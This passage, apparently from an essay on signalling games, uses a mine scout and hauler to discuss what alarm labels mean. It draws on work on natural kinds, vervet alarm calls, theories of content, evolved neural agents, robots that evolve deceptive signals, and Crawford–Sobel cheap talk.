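| Hauler stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hauler enters with apparatus | G | G | −L |

Without the apparatus, gas and flooding have identical payoffs, so the scout can send A for both and B for clear tunnels. With G = 1, the pair then earns 0.85 per tunnel, as much as it would with three separate signals. Even a scout that could easily tell gas from flooding and had a spare letter would gain nothing by reporting the difference.

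If the hauler has the apparatus and L = 20, entering after an A earns 2/3 − 20/3 = −6 on average, because the tunnel holds gas with probability 2/3 and is flooded with probability 1/3.

| Code | Hauler's response, with apparatus | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| A for gas and flooding | Stays out on A | 0.85 |
| A for gas and flooding | Treats A as "gas" and enters | −0.05 |
| Separate letters | Enters unless there is flooding | 0.95 |

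The apparatus is useless to a hauler that has only the old code, and dangerous if someone has translated A as "gas". That mistake would be easy to make, since A occurs in most cases of gas and only when there is gas or flooding.

Gas and flooding share the label A. If we release gas in a dry tunnel, the scout switches from B to A, so A tracks gas there. In a flooded tunnel, the scout already sends A and keeps sending it after we release gas. Someone who tested only dry tunnels would therefore miss that A tracks whether a tunnel is harmful to enter.

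Payoffs can also split one kind of danger into two categories. If a light mask protected the hauler from gas up to a concentration of 50 and nothing protected it above that, the pair would benefit from using one letter for thin gas and another for thick gas.

### Clusters and conventions

Natural clusters in the world might prevent such groupings. On one account of natural kinds, a kind is a set of things whose properties tend to occur together, as feathers, beaks and wings do in birds. Clusters can influence which things share a signal. In *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability*, Jäger models a circle of colours in which only four are common. Blue and green are the most alike, followed by red and yellow. With two signals, the only stable grouping puts red with yellow and blue with green. With three signals, two groupings are stable, but a simulated population spent 18,847 of 20,000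 generations in the one where red and yellow had separate signals and blue and green shared one.

This works because the model gives only a small penalty for confusing similar colours. If blue marked a safe pipe and green a poisonous one, confusing them would be the worst mistake, however alike they looked. *Games and Kinds* (O'Connor, 2016) uses sim-max games to describe two ways in which terms can fail to follow clusters. First, a term may respect the structure of the properties and still be conventional, because another division would have respected it too. Second, where successful action depends on something other than the clusters, we shouldn't expect terms to follow them at all. O'Connor suggests that defenders of cluster kinds could fall back on promiscuous realism, the view that many different ways of sorting things are equally real.

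Barrett (2007), in *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds*, shows how a code can seem to describe natural kinds when there are none. His game has eight equally likely states, each with its own correct act, and no two states are more alike than any other two. Three senders see the state, and each sends 0 or 1 without knowing what the others send. The receiver sees all three signals and who sent each one, so there are eight possible combinations, just enough for the eight states. With the simple urn learning described earlier, about a third of runs approached a perfect code. Most runs did when the agents added three balls after a success and removed one after a failure.

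In a perfect code, each sender divides the states into two groups of four. Barrett imagines Wookiees, from *Star Wars*, whose language developed like this. One sender's signals become "blue" and "green", another's "hot" and "cold", and the third's "odd" and "even". State 2 is then "blue cold even". Wookiee philosophers conclude that colour, temperature and parity are the world's three basic qualities. But other divisions would have worked equally well. There are 8! = 40,320 perfect codes. Even if we count codes as the same when they differ only in which signal a sender uses for which group, 5,040 remain.

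The complete messages still track the states perfectly, so Barrett's example is not evidence against grounding as such, but it shows that interpreting symbols one at a time can mislead. In his example code, state 4 is "green hot even". If state 4 were gas and the other seven states were harmless, every message about gas would include "hot", but so would the messages for three harmless states, and only a quarter of the word's uses would involve gas. An observer who translated "hot" as a gas warning would be wrong, because only the complete message identifies gas.

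When there are fewer signals than states, different codes may not even be translatable into each other. With three states and two signals, agents can succeed at most 2/3 of the time, and all 200 of Barrett's runs approached that rate. Agents can reach it by using one signal for any two of the states. If clear air, gas and flooding were equally likely and each called for a different act, a code that grouped gas with clear air would succeed as often as one that grouped gas with flooding. Every failure counts as equally bad in the game, so the agents have no reason to avoid the first code, which gives a gas-filled tunnel the same signal as a safe one.

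Barrett also argues that accurate prediction would not reveal natural kinds. In another game, the receiver must predict the next state, and the agents develop a code while learning to predict successfully. But the game has only two states, which alternate and can be divided in only one way, so it can't show agents choosing an arbitrary division and predicting successfully with it. A version with eight states would be a better test. If the states followed a fixed cycle, the receiver could learn what came after each complete message under any of the 5,040 divisions, which would support Barrett's conclusion.

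### Usefulness against truth

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) uses evolutionary models of competition to defend a bolder thesis, that selection favours useful perceptions over true ones. In O'Connor's summary of the result, ways of categorising that don't reflect the structure of the world can outperform ways that do. She quotes Donald Hoffman: "Fitness, not accuracy, is the objective function optimized by evolution". Hoffman concludes that there is no reason to think perceptual categories track natural properties.

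The oxygen tunnel shows how labels can follow payoffs rather than the order of the readings. A scout that preserved the order might use one letter for 0 to 50 and the other for 50 to 100. Only a fifth of the tunnels under either letter would be safe, so the hauler would never enter and would earn nothing. A scout that used B for 40 to 60 and A for both extremes would earn the pair 0.2 per tunnel.

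But the advantage disappears with a third letter. A scout that reported "low", "safe" and "high" would preserve the order and also earn 0.2. A scout that reported the exact reading would do the same, if the hauler knew how to act on it. The useful code beats the orderly one only when few signals are available or detail is penalized.

O'Connor objects that Hoffman's conclusion requires a further, unwarranted assumption that payoffs have little to do with the structure of the world. Similar states will often share a label because the same action suits them. A vervet monkey, for example, can use the same escape whether a leopard is 20 or 21 feet away. But very different states may share a label too. If the same escape worked against leopards and human hunters, vervets would have no reason to distinguish them. Similarly, in human colour vision, surfaces that reflect light in almost the same way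 look alike, but so do some that reflect it quite differently.

Edelman replies to Hoffman that perception can be truthful about relations between things, and he expects evolution to favour this. The fan game fits his expectation because its letters preserve the order of the concentrations, but the two-letter oxygen code, which groups the lowest readings with the highest, does not. Whether agents preserve a relation seems to depend on whether their tasks use it.

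Another objection is that Hoffman's argument undermines itself, because the theory of evolution relies on our perceptions of organisms and DNA. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* answers that the argument needs only variation, selection and retention, none of which relies on those perceptions. The dispute matters less for simulated agents, because an experimenter can check the label against the simulated gas without first settling whether human perception is accurate.

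For a hazard label, usefulness and truth are closer than the debate suggests, because a label that follows the harm of entering is following something real. But a useful label can miss a real hazard when the reward omits some of the harm. If the hauler were a robot that gas could not damage, clear air and gas would have the same payoffs, and training would not reward the pair for distinguishing them. Miners who followed the robot into the tunnel would then get no warning of the gas.

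### When goals change

Agents with several goals need finer categories than agents with one. Suppose the hauler sometimes carries breathing apparatus and sometimes doesn't, and the scout cannot see which. Without the apparatus, the hauler needs to know whether a tunnel is clear; with it, only whether the tunnel is flooded. A code that serves both cases perfectly must separate clear air, gas and flooding, which are the physical kinds, even though the agents are not rewarded for identifying physical kinds as such.

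The same reasoning applies to a scale. If one task has a threshold at 20, another at 50 and a third at 80, a fixed code that serves all three perfectly must divide the scale into four ranges. With nine thresholds it needs ten ranges, and the labels begin to show roughly where a state falls on the scale. In general, the code must separate two states whenever at least one task requires different acts in them. This gives defenders of truthful perception a reply to Hoffman. Animals pursue many goals with the same eyes, so categories fitted too closely to one goal would serve them poorly in pursuing others.

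The reply has limits, even in the tunnel. Suppose the hauler carries the apparatus half the time and the other figures are unchanged. With three letters, the pair can earn an average of 0.90 per tunnel. With two, it can earn at most 0.85, by continuing to use one letter for both gas and flooding. A shortage of signals can preserve the old grouping even when separate letters for gas and flooding would earn more in the new task. Agents with enough signals may still fail to find the better code, as happened in many of Barrett's three-state runs, even though each state called for a different act.

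The reply also assumes that the scout doesn't know the hauler's current task. If the scout can see whether the hauler has the apparatus, two letters are enough. It can send A to a hauler without the apparatus when there is gas or flooding, and to a hauler with the apparatus only when there is flooding. The pair then earns the full 0.90, and A means that this hauler should stay out. An observer who recorded the letters and the gas readings, but not the equipment, would see gas with A in some tunnels and with B in others, and might wrongly conclude that the scout was unreliable.

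## What an alarm is about: the threat, safety or the caller's own action

A hauler that stays out when it receives the letter A behaves the same whether A means "there is gas" or "keep away". Biologists face the same ambiguity with vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Experiments showed that other vervets respond to these calls even when there is no predator, but biologists still disagree about what the calls mean. A recent simulation suggests that what a signal means can differ even between teams that do a task equally well.

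### The vervet playbacks

In 1967, Thomas Struhsaker described three vervet alarm calls, each linked to one kind of predator and one kind of response. But a monkey that fled after hearing a call might have seen the predator itself, or copied the caller. To rule out both explanations, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler hid a loudspeaker near wild vervets in Kenya and played recorded calls when no predator was present (*Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, 1980). Leopard calls made the monkeys run into trees, eagle calls made them look up, and snake calls made them look down.

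*Vervet Monkeys*, an unsigned popular account, lists some of the precautions. The researchers waited until the group was quiet, and they never played a monkey's call while that monkey was sitting calmly in view. They filmed the responses, and the people who classified them did not know which call the monkeys had heard. The first monkey to respond had no other monkey to copy, so it must have been responding to the sound.

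Vervets call at fewer kinds of things as they grow up. Fischer (2020), in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, recounts that infants gave eagle calls to many kinds of bird and even to falling leaves. Juveniles called mostly at birds of prey, and adults almost only at the martial eagle, the most dangerous of them. Infants can't have learned to call at leaves from adults, who don't do it. They seem to start with a broad category and learn which members of it are harmless.

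None of this settles whether a snake call means "snake" or "look at the ground", though listeners' responses in different places offer a clue. Fischer notes that vervets consider where they are when deciding whether to run out of a tree or further up it. If the same call leads to different acts in different places, it can't simply mean "climb". It could still mean something more general, such as "get to where this predator can't reach you". Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler themselves cautioned that researchers can learn only so much about meaning from listeners' responses.

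### Functional reference and its critics

In the early 1990s, Marler and other researchers introduced the idea of functional reference, which has two conditions:

1. Callers typically give the call in response to a specific kind of thing.
2. The call produces a specific response in listeners even when that thing is absent.

Such a call works as if the caller were referring to the thing, but the definition doesn't cover what goes on in the caller's mind. Researchers still use the concept. For example, *Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys* applies it to males that responded to recorded calls with appropriate anti-predator behaviour.

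A label that follows a proxy cue can meet both conditions. In the mine where haze always comes with gas, the scout sends A only when there is gas, and the hauler would stay out on receiving A even if an experimenter sent it when there was no gas. An observer would count A as functionally referring to gas, although the scout responds only to the haze. The first condition concerns only what the call coincides with, and tracking requires more than that.

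Critics have questioned whether vervet calls meet even these conditions. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, tested the first condition by using a statistical classifier to sort recorded calls by sound. Fischer (2016), in *Primate vocal production and the riddle of language evolution*, reports that the classifier matched 98.7 per cent of females' alarm calls to the right predator. When the researchers added similar-sounding calls from fights within and between groups, it matched only 71.4 per cent to the right situation. It misclassified 15.8 per cent of eagle calls as calls from fights within the group, but still correctly classified 94.5 per cent of leopard calls.

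Some drop was likely because the classifier now had five categories to choose from instead of three. Even so, an eagle call that sounds like a call from a quarrel is poor evidence of a word for "eagle". Fischer suggests that the calls may reflect similar emotional states, but notes that settling this requires independent evidence of what the animals feel. Listeners may be able to tell an eagle from a quarrel by other means, such as watching the caller.

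The evidence for the second condition was weaker in South Africa. In *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops to terrestrial and aerial predator alarm calls*, Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett (2014) recorded how vervets first responded to natural calls and to playbacks. The counts are from Ducheminsky's thesis, *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys* (2013).

| First response | Natural calls | Playbacks |
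|---|---|---|
| Looked towards the sound | 65 | 94 |
| Took evasive action suited to the predator | 17 | 22 |
| Took evasive action unsuited to the predator | 15 | 18 |
| No visible response | 39 | 20 |
| Total | 136 | 154 |

The high number of looks doesn't show that the calls were uninformative. These monkeys lived in larger, more scattered groups than the Kenyan ones and heard the playbacks from an average of 32 metres away, compared with about 15 metres in Kenya. Those closer to the sound were more likely to take evasive action. A distant monkey may do best to look towards the caller for more information before it runs.

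Distance less easily explains why these monkeys made about as many unsuitable escapes as suitable ones. The near-equal numbers suggest that the monkeys learned from the call that something was wrong, but not what to do about it. However, 40 escapes after playbacks are too few to rule out a modest tendency to choose a suitable one. The South African experiment also left out snake calls, which may produce a more uniform response.

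Some biologists would drop talk of meaning altogether. Michael Owren and Drew Rendall proposed the affect-induction account, in which a call acts directly on the listener's attention and emotions, and the listener learns what tends to follow it. Ducheminsky found that vervets startled in 76.6 per cent of their first responses to recorded vervet alarms, but never at the control sounds, which included human shouts and the barks of baboons and antelopes. Several of these sounds are also abrupt, so abruptness alone probably doesn't explain the startles. In any case, a startled monkey may then work out what the call indicates.

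Other experiments varied what listeners knew before they heard the call. Green monkeys, close relatives of vervets, give similar chirps to leopards and snakes. In *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey*, researchers showed them a model of one predator, then played a chirp given to either the same predator or the other one. If the chirp alone determined the response, the model should have made no difference. According to Fischer, green monkeys use such context when choosing how to respond.

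Green monkeys also gave calls that resembled vervets' eagle alarms when researchers first flew a drone over them. Fischer concludes that the link between an aerial threat and this sound is largely innate. A vervet's eagle call therefore differs from the scout's A, which is arbitrary and could have been B. Fischer compares primate calls to smoke, which indicates fire without being a word for it, and argues that the concept of functional reference is no longer useful for studying language. But she adds that it doesn't matter to the listener whether a call is a convention or an expression of emotion, as long as it helps the listener infer what is happening. The same applies to the hauler when it receives the scout's label.

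### When the call changes the danger

The leopard may also be an important listener. Isbell and Bidner (2016), in *Vervet monkey alarm calls to leopards function as a predator deterrent*, spent 14 months monitoring a sleeping site in Kenya with cameras, sound recorders and GPS collars. Leopards usually hunt by ambush, so a leopard that has been noticed has less reason to stay.

Collared leopards approached the site on eight nights when the recorder was working. On three of them, the monkeys began calling while the leopard was within 200 metres, and each time the leopard changed direction and was at least 200 metres away within 26 minutes. On the four nights without calls, the leopards kept moving forward along the river. On the remaining night, the monkeys called only after they had moved more than 200 metres from the leopard, which stayed where it was.

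Three retreats are a small sample. The larger set of recordings also fits the idea that calls keep leopards away, since calls peaked around dusk and dawn and leopards appeared on camera most often around midnight. But monkeys may call less at midnight because they are asleep or can't see, so the hourly pattern alone doesn't show that the calls had this effect.

If the calls do drive leopards off, they are a poor guide to risk. Isbell and Bidner note that other researchers had mapped danger by counting alarm calls in different places. At this site, that method would imply that the monkeys were in more danger when leopards were further away. The greatest danger probably comes from a nearby leopard that no monkey has noticed, which prompts no calls.

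The same confusion could arise in the mine if A also switched on a ventilation fan that cleared the gas. An inspector who took gas readings ten minutes after each letter would find clean air after A and might conclude that the scout kept raising false alarms.

### Reports, instructions and signals that do both

A signal can report a state of the world ("there is gas") or direct an act ("stay out"). Lewis separated these by asking which player is free to decide. If the scout always sends A for gas and the hauler decides what to do about it, A works as a report. If the scout decides what the hauler should do and the hauler always obeys, A works as an instruction. When both follow fixed rules, there is no reason to prefer either reading.

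The breathing apparatus from the previous section shows the difference between a report and an instruction. If the scout can't see whether the hauler has it, and gas and flooding have separate letters, the hauler decides whether to enter and A is closer to a report. A is closer to an instruction if the scout can see the apparatus and sends A only to haulers that should stay out. The physical signal is the same in both cases, and every exchange is also the same in a mine where no hauler ever carries apparatus.

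The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that many simple signals both describe a situation and direct a response. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in Doctor Dolittle. A leopard call could indicate a leopard and also prompt an escape, without the listening monkey having to infer one from the other. On this view, an observer who insists on translating A as either "gas" or "stay out" is imposing a distinction that the agents have not developed.

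### How a label can be false

Even if A is partly a report, we need to know what it reports. A theory of content has to explain this and also allow for mistakes. If A meant whatever caused the scout to send it, a scout fooled by dust would be correctly reporting dust, and no alarm could be false.

In Fred Dretske's information-based account, a signal carries the information that there is gas only if gas is certain given the signal and what the receiver already knows. A difficulty with this strict standard is that a signal can't carry that information falsely, because a signal that ever occurs without gas doesn't carry it at all.

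Dretske's answer was to distinguish what a signal indicates now from what it has the function of indicating. During learning, a state inside the agent comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates, and so acquires the function of indicating that thing. It can later fail to perform this function, as happens in a false alarm or when a fuel gauge sticks at "full".

This answer doesn't settle whether A's job is to indicate gas or haze, because A indicated both equally well in training. Jerry Fodor raised a related objection. If dust had raised a haze during training, the scout would have sent A for that too. So the scout was disposed all along to signal haze, and the chance absence of dusty tunnels seems a weak reason to say that A meant gas. A defender of Dretske can reply that the pair kept using A because staying out of gas prevented losses. That reply explains A's job by its benefits,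 which brings it close to Millikan's account.

Millikan starts with the agent that uses the signal. For her, the function of a trait is whatever it did in the past that explains why it persisted. A signal's content is the condition that had to hold for the user's response to do its job in the usual way. Applied to the tunnel, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The hauler learned to stay out on A because doing so earned more than going in.
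2. Staying out earned more only because the tunnels held gas. Staying out of a hazy tunnel without gas would have cost the pair G.
3. So the condition that made the response successful was gas, and A means gas.
4. When the scout sends A for dust, the condition doesn't hold, and A is false.

This account doesn't require the signal to be reliable. One of Millikan's examples is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail to warn others of danger. The splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, provided that enough were true for beavers to benefit overall from diving in response.

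It also has a drawback, because the content can't be more specific than the benefit. When the letter A covers both gas and flooding, as in the previous section, it means only that the tunnel is harmful to enter.

Each of the three candidate meanings does well on at least one test. The figures below are for a hauler that stays out whenever it receives A, first in the training mine and then in the mine where the gas is colourless and dust makes a tenth of the tunnels hazy.

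| What A might mean | Information in training | Information in the dusty mine | A sent for dust, with no gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gas" | 0.469 bits | 0 bits | False |
| "Haze" | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | True |
| "Stay out" | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | Obeyed, but a bad instruction |

Reading A as "haze" best predicts when the scout will send it, and reading it as "stay out" predicts what the hauler will do. Reading it as "gas" explains why the pair has the code. On Millikan's account, A still means gas in the dusty mine, even though it no longer carries any information about gas there.

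For safety, the difference between a label's history and its current use matters more than the choice of theory. Saying that a label has the function of warning about gas is a claim about its history. Whether it will warn of gas in the next tunnel depends on whether its use still changes with the gas. A label can therefore have the right meaning by a respectable philosophical standard and still be useless as a warning.

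### Three kinds of call that succeed equally

Nunley (2026), in *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, evolved simulated callers and then cut their communication channels one at a time. This came closer to showing what a call was doing than the vervet studies, in which nobody could look inside the caller.

Two agents move about a square space divided into a four-by-four grid of cells. Each cell has one of two types of cover, assigned at random. A predator attacks five times per trial, once every 150 time steps, and only agents in cells with the safe type of cover survive. Before each attack, one agent, the sentinel, receives a warning of which type will be safe. Its partner gets no warning and has to rely on the sentinel's calls.

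Both agents in a pair run on copies of the same neural network, which has five internal neurons. The network receives the type of cover the agent is on, the warning if the agent is the sentinel, and a sound channel. It controls how the agent moves and whether it calls. The sound channel adds the partner's call to the agent's own call from the previous step, so every agent hears itself, a feature that earlier models of this kind usually left out.

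No one assigned the calls a meaning. Over 150 generations, an evolutionary algorithm kept networks whose pairs of agents survived and altered them at random. Most of a network's score depended on its worst trial. Nunley ran this process more than 2,000 times, and 112 runs (about 5 per cent) produced a network with a perfect score, meaning that both agents survived every attack in all 20 test trials.

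To classify these 112 networks, Nunley tested each one alone, holding its inputs fixed while it was on safe cover, on unsafe cover or without a predator warning. He repeated the tests with self-hearing switched off. Three strategies accounted for 91 of the networks:

- In 44 networks (39 per cent), the agent called from safe cover during a threat and did not need to hear itself.
- In 25 (22 per cent), it called whenever there was a threat, whether or not it was safe, and did not need to hear itself.
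- In 22 (20 per cent), it also called throughout the threat, but it needed to hear its own call to keep up its escape.

Nunley calls these safety callers, alarm indicators and self-regulatory callers. Of the remaining 21, five called from safety and needed to hear themselves, four called only when in danger, and 12 did not differ consistently in their calling between conditions.

Among agents that called during the threat, 47 per cent needed to hear their own calls, compared with 10 per cent of those that called from safety. Nunley explains this by the order of events. A safety caller has already reached cover when it starts to call, so the call can't help it get there. But an agent that calls while escaping can come to use the sound as part of its own control system, much as a person might repeat a phone number aloud while dialling.

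The evidence for that order is mixed. When Nunley switched the cover from unsafe to safe partway through a test, only 15 of the 49 networks that called from safety started calling at the switch, though this was still their most common response.

He then retested all 112 networks on the full task with one or both sources of sound removed. The scores are average fitness, and every network scored 1.0 with both sources intact.

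| Strategy | Cannot hear itself | Cannot hear its partner | Hears neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm indicators | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Preventing partners from hearing each other's calls hurt all three groups equally, so the calls in each group carried something the listener needed. Preventing callers from hearing their own calls barely affected the safety callers but cut the self-regulatory callers' score by more than half. Self-regulatory calls therefore guide the partner and also keep the caller moving properly.

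The classification already relied on a test without self-hearing, so some difference in this column was expected. The new finding is that dependence in a one-agent test with fixed inputs predicted survival in the full two-agent task. The middle row shows that dependence is a matter of degree, since alarm indicators counted as independent in the first test but still lost about a quarter of their score in the second. Nunley acknowledges that the boundaries between groups depend on the chosen thresholds, although the order of the groups stayed the same when he varied them.

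The tests may also not fully support the names of the strategies. An agent cannot sense its partner's position, so a partner that heard a call meaning only "I am safe" would not know from the call alone which type of cover to look for. Nunley averaged the calling rates over the two types of cover, which could hide a network that called mainly from one of them. For some pairs, "the first type is safe" might be a better translation than "I am safe". Finding out would require testing how the partner responds to the same call on each type of cover.

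These networks are tiny, and a larger one with more memory might not need its own call as a reminder. Each agent was also paired with a clone, so we don't know how a safety caller would fare with a partner from an alarm-calling pair. Even so, 112 networks with identical scores used calls that do different things. An observer therefore can't tell from a perfect score whether a call goes with danger, with safety or with the caller's own escape.

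### Is the distinction idle?

A sceptic could reply that if all these pairs survive every attack, it doesn't matter what their calls are about. Reich (2022), in *A theory of interaction semantics*, offers some support for this view. He argues that a signal's meaning lies in what happens when a system processes it, and he counts two signals as equivalent if they lead to equivalent states of the world. The pairs all end up in the same state, alive and under cover, so their calls would count as equivalent.

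The sceptic is right about some cases. If the scout and the hauler both follow fixed rules and the mine never changes, we can translate the alarm as either "gas" or "stay out", because the choice makes no difference to what happens.

But the networks behave alike only while both sources of sound work. Without self-hearing, one group averages 0.90 and another 0.40, so the groups already differed before anyone cut the channel. Reich's approach can account for this difference because it defines meaning by the rules that take a system from one state to the next, and those rules also cover situations that did not arise. The experimenter also has to choose an intervention that reveals the difference. If Nunley had blocked only the partner's calls, all three groups would have scored 0.58.

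An example from Seyfarth and Cheney (2003) shows another drawback of defining meaning by consequences alone. When a male of one Panamanian frog species adds a "chuck" to his call, a rival adds one too, a female approaches, and a bat dives towards the sound. If meaning were the effect on whoever hears the call, the chuck would have three meanings. Millikan's account excludes the bat's response, because attracting bats doesn't explain why male frogs keep calling. It still allows for the rival's response and the female's, and perhaps the chuck has a meaning for each of them.

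In the tunnel, what a label is about determines what happens when equipment fails. Suppose the scout has only a buzzer. One pair uses the buzzer for gas and silence for clear air, while another does the reverse. With gas in a tenth of the tunnels, G = 1 and L = 20, both pairs earn an average of 0.9 per tunnel while the buzzer works. If it breaks and stays silent, the first pair's hauler enters every tunnel and loses 1.1 on average, while the second pair's hauler stays out and earns 0. If the buzzer jams on, the results are reversed. An engineer who knew only that both pairs had perfect records couldn't tell which fault to guard against.

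## Shared and conflicting interests: when a warning stops following the danger

The scout and the hauler have so far shared every gain and loss, so a scout that could detect gas had no reason to hide it. If their rewards differ, the scout may do better by withholding a warning, or by giving one when there is little danger. In experiments with simulated robots, a signal that was reliable among robots with shared interests became misleading among robots that competed. Economists have worked out how much information can still be communicated when interests differ by a given amount.

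### Ten robots between food and poison

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under one and sensing the disc's colour. Each trial lasted a minute, and for every twentieth of a second a robot gained a point if it was at the food or lost one if it was at the poison.

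Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, and no one gave it a meaning. But attracting others to the food indirectly put a robot at a disadvantage, because only eight could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

A small neural network controlled each robot, and 30 initially random genes set its connection strengths. Floreano and colleagues made each colony from either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and bred the next generation from either the best 20 per cent of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20 per cent of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 colonies evolving over 500 generations. For comparison, they also evolved colonies with the blue lights disabled.

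When identical robots evolved under colony-level selection, they signalled near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. Floreano and colleagues tested the response by putting a robot half a metre from a stationary one with its blue light on and checking whether the first robot moved closer or further away. Robots tended to approach the light in all 12 food-signalling runs and to avoid it in seven of the eight poison-signalling runs, so whether the light worked as a warning depended on the population.

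Unlike the scout's A and B, these two codes produced different scores. Colonies that signalled food averaged 259.6, and those that signalled poison averaged 197.0. Floreano and colleagues suggest that signalling food worked better because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and others can see its blue light even when the crowd hides the red light. Yet no population switched codes in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signals or only its responses would have broken the existing code, so performance would have had to fall before it could rise.

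| Robots in a colony | Selection of | Effect of having blue lights | Time poison-signallers spent signalling at the poison | Runs that switched from poison to food in the last 200 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Better performance | 82.3% | 0 |
| Identical | Individuals | Better performance | 18.3% | 3 |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Better performance | 24.0% | 1 |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Worse performance | – | – |

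The switches occurred only where poison signals were infrequent, probably because a population has less to lose by abandoning a weak warning.

In the last row, robots tended to emit blue light far from the food in all 20 runs. In 17 of those runs, they still tended to approach blue light. The signal led them away from food, and their colonies did worse than colonies without lights. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive signalling, but it requires no intention to deceive. A robot that drew others away from the food faced less competition there, so its genes were more likely to spread.

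The robots may have kept approaching a misleading light because blue light had earlier led them to food. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the first robots lit up at random, and because robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there. Once most robots approached blue light, a robot could gain by lighting up away from the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations but had not disappeared by the end.

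### Hiding the food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this explanation with unrelated robots under individual selection. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the direction of the brightest blue light predicted the direction of the food. When they forced the robots to light up at random, the light became informative as the robots got better at finding food, and the robots evolved to approach the light.

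When the use of the light could evolve too, its information about food peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison. They also lit up less at the food than in the rest of the arena, so the pattern came from robots going dark at the food rather than marking the poison. An observer who compared only the food and the poison might mistake the blue light for a poison warning.

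The information never fell to zero. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up at the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less by doing so. Selection against such signals therefore weakened, and mutation kept producing more of them. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up at the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light instead of approaching it, so the light had no single meaning across the whole population.

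In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011) then varied how closely the robots were related. Each group had eight robots, with room for six at the food, and the best individuals were always selected. They defined relatedness as the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender, and tested values of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1, with 30 populations for each. Signal reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), and so did performance (0.64). When the robots could not see blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to performance, which suggests that relatedness had helped by changing how the robots communicated.

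Hamilton's rule, which Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested with foraging robots, explains why relatedness matters. A costly act that helps others spreads when

r × b > c

where r is relatedness, b is the benefit to those helped and c is the cost to the helper. If calling others to the food gains them 10 points and costs the caller 4, calling spreads only when relatedness is above 0.4. Agents trained by reward have no relatives, but a designer can create a similar effect by counting part of each agent's reward towards its partner's.

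The 2011 experiment also showed that counting signals is a poor way to judge their reliability. Populations that signalled more performed worse when the robots were unrelated (a correlation of −0.49) and better when they were clones (0.88), with no significant link at the three intermediate levels of relatedness. Mitri and colleagues measured reliability from what the receiving robots saw, and it went with better performance at every level of relatedness above zero. Likewise, a scout that warns often may be conscientious, or it may be trying to keep the hauler away.

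### How much a biased scout can convey

The robots followed a light that misled them. A hauler that knew the scout's interests could instead allow for them when interpreting its signals. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) asked what a sender and a receiver can communicate when both know how their interests differ and a message affects them only through the receiver's response. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

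The fan game from the section on categories illustrates their answer, with the gas concentration m now measured from 0 to 1. If the hauler sets the fan to y, the hauler still loses (y − m)², but the scout loses (y − m − b)². The bias b is how much higher the scout wants the fan set than the hauler does, for example because only the hauler pays for the power.

If the hauler believed exact readings, the scout would add b to each one. A hauler that expected this would subtract b, and the scout would then add more, so exact reporting could not last. The scout can still report which range the concentration is in. Crawford and Sobel showed that an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, always has this form. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof that such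 equilibria exist and supplied a new proof showing that the theorem was correct.

In the lecture slides *Module 4*, Jiang (2025) derives the boundaries between the ranges, written a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ = 1.

1. When the scout reports a range, the hauler's best fan setting is the middle of that range.
2. At a boundary aᵢ, the scout must do equally well by reporting the range below or the range above. Its preferred setting, aᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two fan settings.
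3. This gives aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b, so each range is wider than the one below it by 4b.
4. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be above 0, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, two ranges are possible because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, but three are not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The table gives the most informative code for several levels of bias.

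| Bias b | Number of ranges | Boundaries | Information about gas | Hauler's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 2.06 bits | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 1.40 bits | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.88 bits | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.47 bits | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0 bits | 0.083 |

When b is 0.25 or higher, the scout's messages convey no information, even though both players would still like the fan to run faster when there is more gas.

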